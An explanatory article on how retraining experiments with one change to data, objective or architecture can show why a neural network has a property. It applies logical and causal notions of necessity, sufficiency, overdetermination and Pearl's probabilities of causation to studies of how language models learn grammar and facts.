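# What Retraining Experiments Show About Why a Neural Network Has a Property: Necessity, Sufficiency and Cause

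## What a retraining experiment compares

A neural network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour beforehand, so it is often unclear where a trained network's properties came from. Researchers can investigate a property by training the network again with one thing changed and checking whether the property still appears. Linguists do this to find out which sentences a learner needs to acquire a rule of grammar. Others use it to trace a model's factual knowledge or gender bias to its training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) brings together such studies and proposes a common procedure for them.

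A *retraining contrast* compares networks that go through the same training except for one deliberate change to the data, the objective or the architecture. Each side of the contrast is an *arm*, for example the runs without a certain type of sentence. The *training factor* is the feature of training whose effect is in question. The *property* is the behaviour or internal structure to be explained in the trained network, as scored by a stated measure.

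### What goes into a training run and what comes out

"The cup was dropped by a boy" is ordinary English. "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not, although "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, asked what in ordinary text lets a language model tell such verbs apart. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, and thereby to whole sentences. Their training runs, like any others, had five ingredients:

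- The data. Here this was 100 million words from web pages, about as much language as an English speaker has met by adolescence.
- The objective, which is the quantity that training pushes down. For a language model it is usually a *loss* that is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.
- The architecture, meaning the layout of the computation that the weights fill in. Leong and Linzen used a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, with 117 million weights.
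- The learning rule. It takes a small batch of text, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next batch.
- The seed, a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order in which the text arrives.

Retraining produces a set of weights, and researchers must then measure the property they want to compare. Leong and Linzen measured what they call the passive drop, the difference in log-probability between an active sentence and its passive counterpart. This difference is a better measure than the passive sentence's score alone, because a rare verb makes both sentences less probable. In networks trained on the unmodified text, a verb's passive drop had a correlation of about 0.9 with English speakers' ratings.

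Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write training and measurement as one function. A list of numbers $w$ gives the weight of each available example, with zero for an excluded example. The learning algorithm $A$, which includes everything else about the training set-up, turns $w$ into a trained network. A measurement $\phi$ then gives the network a score, $f(w) = \phi(A(w))$. Comparing two choices of training data means evaluating $f$ at two values of $w$ with $A$ and $\phi$ fixed. Comparing objectives or architectures means changing $A$ and keeping $w$ fixed.

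### Kinds of contrast

The simplest change is to remove sentences from the training text. In Leong and Linzen's corpus, the verb *drop* occurred 3,279 times in active sentences with an object and 1,146 times in the passive, while *last* occurred 723 times and 4 times. They deleted 26 of the active sentences with *drop* and all but 18 of the passive ones, to match the active-to-passive ratio for *last*, about 181 to 1. Then they trained five networks on the altered corpus and compared them with five trained on the original. The passive drop, which is how much lower a network scores a verb's passive sentences than its active ones, increased for *drop* but stayed well below that for *last*.

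They also tried adding a made-up verb to the corpus, only in active sentences, at various frequencies and in various kinds of context. And they tried replacing verbs such as *drop* with verbs such as *last* in active sentences, so that the surrounding words suggested a different meaning for the verb. Replacement can also alter the statistics of a whole corpus. Chan and Huang (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, trained small models on a task that required choosing between entities named in the prompt. Early in training, the models chose by how common the entity was. When Chan and Huang made all entities equally common, instead of keeping the natural pattern of a few very common names and many rare ones, this early phase weakened and the models learned the task faster.

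Masking part of the loss leaves the text unchanged but excludes the model's errors on certain words from training. If one masked the word *dropped* wherever it follows *was*, the network would still receive every passive of *drop* as input and use it as context for the words after it, but would never be corrected for failing to predict *dropped* there. Masking therefore removes less than deletion does, although giving a whole example zero weight, as in Ilyas and Engstrom's notation, is equivalent to leaving it out.

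Finally, experimenters can keep the training text the same and change the objective, so that the training factor is a feature of the task rather than the text. For example, a model might be trained to fill in blanked-out words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next word, or its loss might include an extra penalty for some behaviour.

### What retraining adds to a correlation

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Researchers can also connect data with behaviour, using less compute, by counting things in the training text and checking whether the counts correlate with what the model does. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model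 with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand.

That still leaves open whether the documents were the cause. Questions about obscure things may be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to the number of documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that people answering a similar set of questions did best on the rare ones, which is evidence against rare questions being harder in general. But those people had the relevant passage in front of them, and a question that is easy with the passage could still be hard for a network without it.

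Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted all the matching documents, and trained a new model of 4.8 billion weights on the remaining text. Compared with a model trained on the full text, it did far worse on questions that had lost many documents and about the same on questions that had lost few. This is much better evidence than the correlation between document count and accuracy, but it has one weakness, which they acknowledge. The deletion removed about 30% of the text, so the new model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. They responded by looking only at the questions whose documents were deleted. That does not really solve the problem, because a generally weaker model would lose accuracy on those questions too. Testing both models on equally well-documented questions whose documents were left in place would have shown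 how much of the loss was general.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence*, included a check of this sort. They wanted to know which sentences help a small model learn 15 grammatical phenomena without being direct examples of them. For each phenomenon, they picked 60,000 candidate sentences using an *influence function*, an estimate of how strongly each training sentence affects the model's answers, and retrained the model without them. In another arm they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies, so both arms lost the same amount of text. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more in every case, by a median of about 12 percentage points. In a further arm they removed the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences, so resemblance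 to the test was a poor guide to which sentences mattered.

Verbs like *last* seldom occur in the passive, and they also describe events that don't affect their object, as when a meeting lasts an hour. These two properties go together across English verbs, so counting passives cannot show which one a learner relies on. Deleting passive sentences with *drop* from the training data separates the two, because the verb becomes rarer in the passive while the remaining sentences still describe events that affect the object, such as someone dropping a cup on the floor. Leong and Linzen concluded that frequency and meaning each contribute.

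Causal conclusions are possible without retraining. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) starts from a diagram of which variables could affect which, and uses standard statistical methods to estimate effects for 32 models that were already trained. If the diagram omits a common cause of two variables, the correlation it produces can be mistaken for an effect of one on the other. In a retraining experiment, researchers set the factor directly, which rules out the things that usually accompany it in natural text as rival explanations, provided the change did not alter them too.

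The computation required limits which networks researchers can retrain for comparison. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their checks, which took about 5,700 hours of processor time even though each model had only 67 million weights. Most retraining experiments therefore use small networks, and applying their results to large ones requires a further inference. Chan and Huang ran their experiments on models of 163 million weights and then found the same phases of learning in OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion. That is encouraging, but they had no differently trained model of the larger size to compare it with.

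### Three questions behind one "because"

Suppose someone says that a network rejects "was lasted by" because *last* hardly ever occurred in the passive in its training text. This could be a claim about what tends to produce such rejections in similar networks, or about what produced the rejection in this one. A listener may also take it as an explanation of how the network now computes its low score. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

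The claim about networks of a sort is a *general* causal claim, and it concerns an average or a distribution. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) puts the reason plainly: since training involves chance, a dataset determines a distribution over trained networks and not a single network. If the seed $s$ enters the earlier formula as a second input, and $w'$ is the changed data, the average effect of the change is

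$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(A(w',s)) - \phi(A(w,s))\big].$$

Each arm needs several seeds, because networks trained on identical data differ from one another, and a gap between two single runs may reflect only that variation. The amount of variation depends on the property. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one arm was trained on artificial strings of brackets before any natural text. Across three seeds, the gain on a group of practical tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the effect on a broad test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found training mostly consistent across seeds, with some outlier runs.

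A *single-case* claim is about one network that already exists. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) separates the artifact, one trained model, from the procedure that made it. A factor can make a property more common among the networks a procedure produces without being the reason a particular network has it. Suppose nine in ten networks trained with some factor have a property, and two in ten trained without it do. The factor promotes the property, but any one of the nine might have had it anyway, and we can't tell which from the averages.

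Ilyas and Engstrom study a single network by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that training has only one possible outcome for each dataset. The effect on that network is then $\phi(A(w',s^*)) - \phi(A(w,s^*))$, where $s^*$ is its own seed. What counts as the same run is still partly a choice, because removing a sentence shifts the later sentences into different batches. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) retrained image generators with one picture missing and put an all-black picture in its place so that everything else stayed where it was.

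A *distal cause* is a factor in training that led to the property, while the *proximal mechanism* is the computation inside the trained network that produces the property when the network runs. For the rejected passive, the scarcity of passives of *last* in the training text is only a candidate distal cause, because the experiment removed passives of *drop* and added none of *last*. The network no longer has access to that text when it scores a sentence, so something in its weights must produce the low score. The network might store a restriction on *last* in particular, or it might group *last* with *cost* and similar verbs and treat them all alike. Both mechanisms could produce the same score and the same response to retraining.

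Researchers usually look for the proximal mechanism by *ablation*, which means switching off a component of the trained network and observing the effect on its output. Like retraining without the factor, ablation removes something and compares the results, but it removes a component from a network that has already been trained with the factor present. In retraining, the whole network develops without the factor.

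Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of the network may compensate for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model is ablated, another increases its contribution and makes up for part of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this kind of compensation in a network that has to prefer the right name in a sentence over a competing one. Switching off the three components chiefly responsible changed the gap between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup components took over. Switching off the three and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter who switched off only the three would have thought them nearly irrelevant. A retrained network can compensate as well, but it does so over the whole course of training, by learning the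 same behaviour from other evidence.

Ablation can stand in for retraining in an ensemble that Dai and Gifford designed for this purpose. They trained image generators on different but overlapping parts of the pictures and averaged their outputs. To remove one picture's influence, they switched off every generator that had trained on it. In small tests, the drop in a class of image after ablation was comparable to the drop after retraining without that class. The method works because the generators trained separately, so each picture influenced only a known set of them. When a single network trains on all the pictures, any weight may be affected by any example, so there is no such set to switch off.

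## How necessity, sufficiency and cause are defined for training runs

Researchers often call a factor in the training data necessary for a property if the property disappears when they remove the factor, and sufficient if the property appears when they add it. Both words come from logic, where they have stricter meanings than any retraining experiment can support.

### Strict and set-up-relative meanings

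In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe how the parts of a conditional are related. A conditional is a statement of the form "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. When it is true, p is sufficient for q and q is necessary for p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. This means that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk or, equivalently, that having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

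The exchange between necessary and sufficient conditions does not work for causes. The encyclopedia discusses the sentence "If you touch me, I'll scream". The touch would cause the scream, but nobody would call the scream a necessary condition of the touch. Unlike the conditional of logic, a causal claim has a direction, from cause to effect.

Suppose that language models trained on a mixture of web text reliably close every bracket they open, and researchers suspect that they learned this from the computer code in the mixture. Read strictly, "code is necessary" means that no network closes its brackets without having trained on code, and "code is sufficient" means that every network trained on text that includes code closes its brackets. Both claims are false, for uninteresting reasons. Code isn't strictly necessary because one could copy the weights of a network that closes its brackets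 into a new network and not train it at all. It isn't strictly sufficient because a network would learn nothing from code if the size of its weight changes were set to zero.

An experiment can support a claim about a particular set-up, meaning the rest of the data, the objective, the architecture, the learning rule and the amount of training. A factor is *necessary in a set-up* if the property does not arise when the factor is absent and everything else stays the same. A factor is *sufficient in a set-up* if the set-up lacked the property and adding the factor produces it.

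A single comparison between retrained networks can support both a necessity claim and a sufficiency claim. If networks trained with code close their brackets and otherwise identical networks trained without it do not, then removing code from the first training mixture eliminates bracket-closing, and adding code to the second produces it. When experiments start from different set-ups, one claim can hold without the other. Researchers might remove code from a large web corpus in one experiment and add it to a corpus of children's stories in another. Code could be enough to teach bracket-closing to a network that otherwise reads only stories, yet be unnecessary in the web corpus because mathematical writing there teaches the same thing.

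Ordinary causal questions depend on a background in the same way. Mackie (1965) pointed out in *Causes and Conditions* that "What causes influenza?" is incomplete. Someone asking it may want to know what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the *causal field*. A feature shared by every case in the field cannot be the answer. In a retraining contrast, the field is defined by everything the two arms share, so if all the networks are transformers, the comparison cannot show whether being a transformer matters.

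### A dispute over the words in biology

Biologists have argued over these words because they run the same kind of experiment. A geneticist disables a gene and checks whether a process stops, or makes the gene active where it normally isn't and checks whether the process starts there. Neuroscientists do this with groups of neurons, for instance by modifying them so that light switches them on or off. If both experiments succeed, biologists usually call the gene or the neurons "necessary and sufficient". The 2018 *Nature* editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* put the number of papers using the phrase at about 3,500 a year.

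Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, called this use a logical fallacy and objected to "sufficient" in particular. A fruit fly needs the gene *eyeless* to develop a retina, but it needs many other genes too. Biologists nevertheless often describe *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for retina development. In a passage quoted in Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara accepted that activating one gene or neuron can be enough to trigger an effect in an experiment, but denied that it is enough to carry out the whole effect. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but ultimately advised against relying on any such phrase and recommended spelling out the limits of what each experiment suggests.

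They also thought the strict standard had led neuroscientists to overlook real causes. *Command neurons* are cells that set off a whole behaviour, and *The command neuron concept* proposed defining them as cells both necessary and sufficient for starting it. The Mauthner cell, which is responsible for a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, fails that test. So few cells pass it that neuroscientists came to doubt that command neurons exist.

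Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition. "Necessary" means that disabling the gene prevented the process, and "sufficient" means that activating the gene made the process occur in excess, or at an unusual time or place. A gene can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a second gene does the same job. They add that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that a piece of DNA in a test tube of water would carry out the process.

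This is a good defence of the phrase in genetics, where readers know what a normal fly is and can fill in the missing background. Readers can't do this for retraining, because there is no normal training run. Experimenters choose the rest of the set-up, and another laboratory may have chosen differently. The Yoshiharas' advice to spell out the limits therefore applies even more to retraining than to the field they wrote it for. Even in neuroscience, the background is less settled than it looks. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay notes that experimenters seldom know the chemical state of the circuits between the neurons they stimulate and the behaviour they observe. A slightly different experiment can therefore lead to a different verdict, and she concludes that "sufficiency is always a conditional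 claim".

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" is ambiguous when researchers manipulate a whole population of neurons, because some neurons may account for the effect of switching the population on and others for the effect of switching it off. Anderson and Sternberg would then call the neurons necessary and sufficient "as a population". The same ambiguity applies to training data, because training factors are nearly always populations. If "code" means a hundred thousand files, the files that teach a network trained on stories to close brackets may not be the ones whose removal hurts a network trained on the web.

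They also distinguish *permissive* from *instructive* factors. Petrol is permissive because a car won't move without it, but a full tank makes the car go no faster than a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The car stays still if either is removed, so an experimental arm without the factor can't show which kind it is. Researchers also need arms with different amounts of the factor.

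### Causes as parts of a sufficient combination

Mackie's own account of causes begins with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. According to Mackie, the investigators mean that the short circuit was part of a combination of conditions that was enough for the fire, and that the rest of the combination would not have been enough without it. He called such a factor an *INUS condition*, because it is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient combination.

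In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if there are some $X$ and $Y$ such that

$$P \iff (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

where neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough for $P$ by itself. In the bracket case, $A$ is the code. $X$ might be a network that can take in a long stretch of text at once, together with enough training. $Y$ might be mathematical writing under the same conditions.

According to Mackie, someone who says that $A$ caused $P$ on a particular occasion is often also claiming that $A$ and $X$ were both present, and that every alternative in $Y$ that does not involve $A$ was absent. He allows for simpler cases in which there is no $X$ or no $Y$, and says that $A$ is then "at least" an INUS condition. He roughly summarizes the claim as saying that the cause was necessary and sufficient for the effect "in the circumstances".

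A retraining contrast is well suited to testing such a claim. If the networks trained with code close their brackets, then $X$ must have been present, because code would have had no effect without it. If the otherwise identical networks trained without code do not, then $Y$ must have been absent, because $Y$ would have produced the property even without code. The contrast does not reveal what $X$ consists of. Another laboratory may train a smaller network on the same code and find no effect, and both results can be correct because the smaller network may lack $X$.

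Mackie's formula assumes that some complete combination of conditions guarantees the result. Training involves chance, but it fits the formula if the random seed counts as part of $X$. Code may then be enough to produce the result with one seed but not with another.

The account has a known weakness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) retells the standard example. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London then go home. Given suitable background conditions, the Manchester hooters are part of a combination that is always followed by Londoners leaving work, so they qualify as an INUS condition. But silencing them would not keep anyone in London at work. The account goes wrong because it relies on regularities, and two effects of a common cause regularly occur together. Retraining avoids this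 error because the experimenters set the factor themselves.

### Counterfactual dependence and overdetermination

The main rival to Mackie's account is the philosopher David Lewis's, which most experiments on networks assume. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a version in which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Retraining without the factor directly tests what happens when C does not occur.

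The test fails when two or more factors are present and each would have produced the effect without the others. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke the bottle.

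Suppose the web corpus contains code and mathematics, and either alone would have taught the networks to close brackets. Networks retrained without code still close them, as do networks retrained without mathematics, so an experimenter who stops there will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Only an arm that removes both, or arms that add each one to a corpus containing neither, would reveal the mistake. Mueller similarly recommends that researchers experimenting on the components of a trained network activate inactive components as well as ablate active ones. With $n$ candidate factors, there are $2^n$ combinations of presence and absence, so retraining on all of them soon becomes impractical.

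Tests of causation disagree about whether the code caused the property in such a case. By Lewis's test, the property does not depend on the code. Mackie's 1965 conditions for a particular occasion also fail, because an alternative was present. But a test from legal theory counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was jointly sufficient for the effect. Code belongs to such a set, and so does mathematics. Which test to use depends on the purpose. Lewis's test suits someone who wants to get rid of the property, because deleting the code alone will not do it. The same test would mislead someone who wants to know where the property can come from.

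Mueller also discusses *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a second would have produced it if the first had been absent. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have reached it. Something similar could easily happen in training. A network's weights change only to the extent that it predicts badly, so if it learns to close brackets from the code early on, the mathematics it sees later will have little effect on that skill. A network retrained without code could then learn to close brackets from the mathematics instead, and the result would look the same as overdetermination.

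Removing a factor without losing the property is therefore weak evidence that the factor played no part. Biologists on both sides of their dispute agree. Anderson and Sternberg note that other circuits can take over during the days or weeks in which an animal recovers from a brain lesion, and that quick, reversible inhibition of a structure has sometimes had effects when lesions of it had none. Retraining, like recovery from a lesion, gives other parts time to compensate. The safe conclusion is that a part is "dispensable given a defined set of conditions", as *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* puts it.

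It is uncertain how often the problem arises in practice. Mueller admits that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination among the components of large language models, although looser redundancy is common. Several causes usually add up, so removing one makes a small but measurable difference. This is a reason to record a graded score as well as a pass or fail in retraining experiments, since removing code might lower the average score even if every network still passes.

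Counterfactual dependence also need not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. It does not follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, researchers might show that code led a network to develop a component that tracks open brackets, and that ablating this component stops the network from closing them. They would not have shown that a network trained without code fails to close its brackets, since it might have developed a different component from the mathematics. To show that, they have to retrain without code and measure whether the network closes its brackets.

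### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

So far the property has appeared in either every network of an arm or none, but in practice some seeds produce it and others don't. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses Judea Pearl's definitions, which measure necessity and sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training run, let $Y_1$ be 1 if the run would produce the property with the factor and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_0$ be the same for that run without the factor. $X$ records whether the run actually had the factor, and $Y$ whether it actually produced the property.

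- The *probability of necessity* is $\text{PN} = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$. Among runs that had the factor and produced the property, it is the share that would not have produced it without the factor.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is $\text{PS} = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$. Among runs that lacked both, it is the share that would have produced the property if they had been given the factor.
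- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is $\text{PNS} = P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0)$, the share of all runs that produce the property with the factor and only with it.

The probability of necessity (PN) is at issue in a lawsuit over whether a chemical caused someone's illness. The probability of sufficiency (PS) matters to an official who wants to know how many healthy people the chemical would make ill.

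The difficulty is that an ordinary experiment measures only two rates, the rate $p_1$ of the property in the arm with the factor and the rate $p_0$ in the arm without it. Runs fall into four types. Let $b$ be the share that produce the property only with the factor, $c$ the share that produce it only without the factor, $a$ the share that produce it either way and $d$ the share that never do. Then $p_1 = a + b$ and $p_0 = a + c$, and PNS is $b$. Subtracting gives $b = p_1 - p_0 + c$. Since $c$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at least $p_1 - p_0$. It also cannot exceed $p_1$, nor the share $b + d = 1 - p_0$ of runs that lack the property without the factor. Hence

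$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are as tight as the two rates allow. If the experimenters decide which runs get the factor, so that nothing influences both the factor and the outcome, the other two quantities follow by division:

$$\text{PN} = \frac{\text{PNS}}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{\text{PNS}}{1 - p_0}.$$

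Suppose researchers train networks with 20 seeds in each arm, and 18 networks close their brackets when the training text includes code, while 6 do when it does not. Then $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.3$. PNS lies between 0.60 and 0.70, PN between 0.67 and 0.78, and PS between 0.86 and 1. So if one of the 18 successful networks is picked at random, the chance that it would have failed without the code is at least two in three.

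The same average effect can come with very different values of PN and PS. If a property appears in 10% of runs with the factor and in none without it, PN is 1 and PS is 0.1. The factor is necessary in that set-up but seldom sufficient. If the property appears in all runs with the factor and in 90% without it, PN is 0.1 and PS is 1. The factor is now sufficient, but most runs would have had the property anyway. The average effect is ten percentage points in both cases. More generally, PN is 1 whenever $p_0$ is zero, and PS is 1 whenever $p_1$ is one, provided the property is sometimes present with the factor and sometimes absent without it. The factor is then necessary in the first case, and sufficient in the second, without exception in that set-up.

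The range shrinks to a single value if we assume *monotonicity*, which means that the factor never prevents the property. No run then has the property only without the factor, so $c$ is zero. PNS is exactly $p_1 - p_0$, and in the example PN is 0.67 and PS is 0.86. Epidemiologists often report this value of PN as the share of cases attributable to an exposure, but Tian and Pearl complain that they rarely state the assumption. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which relies on monotonicity for some of its results, notes that it may not hold in practice. It is also doubtful for training runs, because adding code changes every later weight update, and a seed that learns bracket-closing from other text without the code might fail to learn it with the code.

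With 20 seeds per arm, sampling error adds more uncertainty than the gap between the bounds. The standard error of $p_1 - p_0$ in the example is about 0.12, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.36 to 0.84, while the bounds on PNS are only 0.10 apart. Precise estimates need many more runs, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) tries to work out how many observations they require.

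These quantities also inherit two problems from the ideas behind them. First, they treat a property as present or absent, so a graded score needs a cut-off, and the choice can change PN considerably. Second, PN is a probability of counterfactual dependence, so if every network would have learned to close its brackets from mathematics anyway, PN for code is zero, however much code contributed to the networks trained on it.

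### Pairing runs by seed

Tian and Pearl remark that the joint event in PNS "can never be observed". The same patient cannot both take the aspirin and not take it. Neural networks seem to avoid this problem, because researchers can train two networks from the same seed, one with the factor and one without, and compare the outcomes seed by seed.

Suppose the researchers in the bracket experiment did this with their 20 seeds and found that 13 had the property only with code, five had it in both arms, one had it in neither, and one had it only without code. The rates in the two arms are still 18 and 6 out of 20, but PNS now has a definite value of 13/20, or 0.65. PN is 13/18, or 0.72, and PS is 13/14, or 0.93. The one seed with the property only without code contradicts monotonicity. Only three arrangements of the seeds are possible with these totals, and the other two give the lower and upper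 bounds on PNS, PN and PS.

| | Fewest switched by code | As found | Most switched by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property only with code | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Property in both arms | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Property in neither arm | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Property only without code | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| PNS | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| PN | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| PS | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

All this assumes that two runs with the same seed are the same run under different conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish average effects from what would have happened in the same instance, and warn that evidence about average effects does not justify claims about a particular instance. They have in mind a trained network and a particular prompt, so a researcher can keep the instance the same by running the same prompt through the same weights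 with one internal value changed. It is less clear what has to stay the same for two training runs to count as the same instance.

The argument for pairing is that training is a computer program. If we fix the starting weights and the order of the data, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, and the software and hardware behave deterministically, anyone can compute what a given run would have produced on the other text.

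A shared seed does not fix the order of the data if one corpus has fewer examples than the other, so the two runs may share little except their starting weights. Replacing each removed example with a filler, such as Dai and Gifford's black picture, keeps the order the same, but researchers have to choose the filler, and a different one might change the outcome for a given seed. Rewriting the program to draw its random numbers in another order would also change which runs form a pair, although it makes no difference to how the networks learn. This could change the paired PN but not the bounds, which depend only on the rates in each arm.

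Researchers can check whether sharing a seed matters by comparing the paired results with those expected if the outcomes in the two arms were independent. The expected number of seeds that produce the property only with code would then be 20 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 12.6. The expected numbers for both arms, neither arm and only without code would be 5.4, 1.4 and 0.6. The invented results of 13, 5, 1 and 1 match these numbers after rounding. They therefore give no sign that a seed that succeeds in one arm is more likely to succeed in the other, and pairing the networks at random would on average have given much the same PN.

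A more direct check is to repeat the runs without code several times for each seed, keeping the starting weights and changing only the order of the data. If repeats from the same starting weights nearly always agree, those weights largely determine the outcome, and it makes sense to say that a particular network would have failed without code. If three in ten repeats succeed whatever the starting weights, pairing runs by seed gives no information beyond the overall success rate. We can then say of a successful network only that a similar run without code would have had a 70% chance of failing.

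## Removing a grammatical construction from the training text

Grammar is convenient for testing claims of necessity because a program can find most of the sentences that contain a given construction. In *filtered-corpus training*, experimenters delete those sentences, train a new network on the rest, and test it on the construction they removed. Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They took their tests from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The dress crumples" and "The dresses crumples". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

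Accuracy generally fell only modestly. The networks had apparently learned much of each pattern from *indirect evidence*, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but still give information about it. The experiment didn't show which sentences those were.

### "A beautiful five days"

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies a construction for which linguists can make good guesses about the indirect evidence. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". This is called the AANN construction, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. Misra and Mahowald's program found 2,448 instances, about one in every 4,700 utterances, in BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words that includes conversations, film subtitles, children's books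 and Wikipedia.

The experiment compared transformers trained on the full corpus with transformers trained on the same corpus without its 2,448 instances of the article-adjective-numeral-noun (AANN) construction. Each network had 97 million weights, and there were three seeds for each corpus. The test used 2,027 AANN sentences that people had rated above 7 out of 10, and none of their AANNs occurred in the training text. Each sentence had four corrupted versions, which for "a beautiful five days" would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A network got an item right only if it scored the good version above all four.

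The score for a construction $C$ was

$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_u(C)},$$

where $|C|$ is its length, $p_m$ is the network's probability and $p_u$ is the probability one would get from the frequencies of the individual words. Dividing by $p_u$ is important in a deletion experiment. Otherwise a network could look worse at the construction merely because the deletions had made words like "days" rarer.

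Networks trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and networks trained without AANNs got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which is one half to the fourth power. This is too low, because all four comparisons involve the same good sentence. A network that scored the five versions at random would rank the good one first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%. Simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it got no items right, so short word sequences do not explain the result.

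### Ruling out other explanations

Deleting sentences leaves less text to train on, so Misra and Mahowald repeated other utterances until every network trained on the same amount. They chose the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, separately for each version of the corpus. This keeps a poorly suited rate from putting any version at a disadvantage, but differences in results between versions could then partly reflect the learning rate.

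A more serious worry is that the program missed some AANNs, leaving examples for the networks to learn from. Misra and Mahowald labelled samples of sentences by hand to see how many AANNs the program could find. The first version found 29 of 49. An improved version found 18 of 24 in a new sample, and after further changes the program found 17 of 18 in a third. If it finds 17 in every 18, about 140 AANNs remained in the filtered corpus. But 18 is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval for the program's success rate goes down to about 73%, which would leave about 900.

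To test whether a few hundred AANNs missed by the removal could matter, the researchers replaced 300 of the AANNs with scrambled versions, using the order "a five beautiful days" in one experiment and "five beautiful a days" in another. If 300 examples were enough to teach a word order, these networks should have become better at the scrambled order. The results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the scrambled examples were at a disadvantage that leftover AANNs would not have had. The corpus still contained more than 2,000 examples in the correct order, and ordinary English offers little else to support the scrambled ones. Putting 100, 300 or 1,000 real AANNs back into the cleaned corpus would be a better test.

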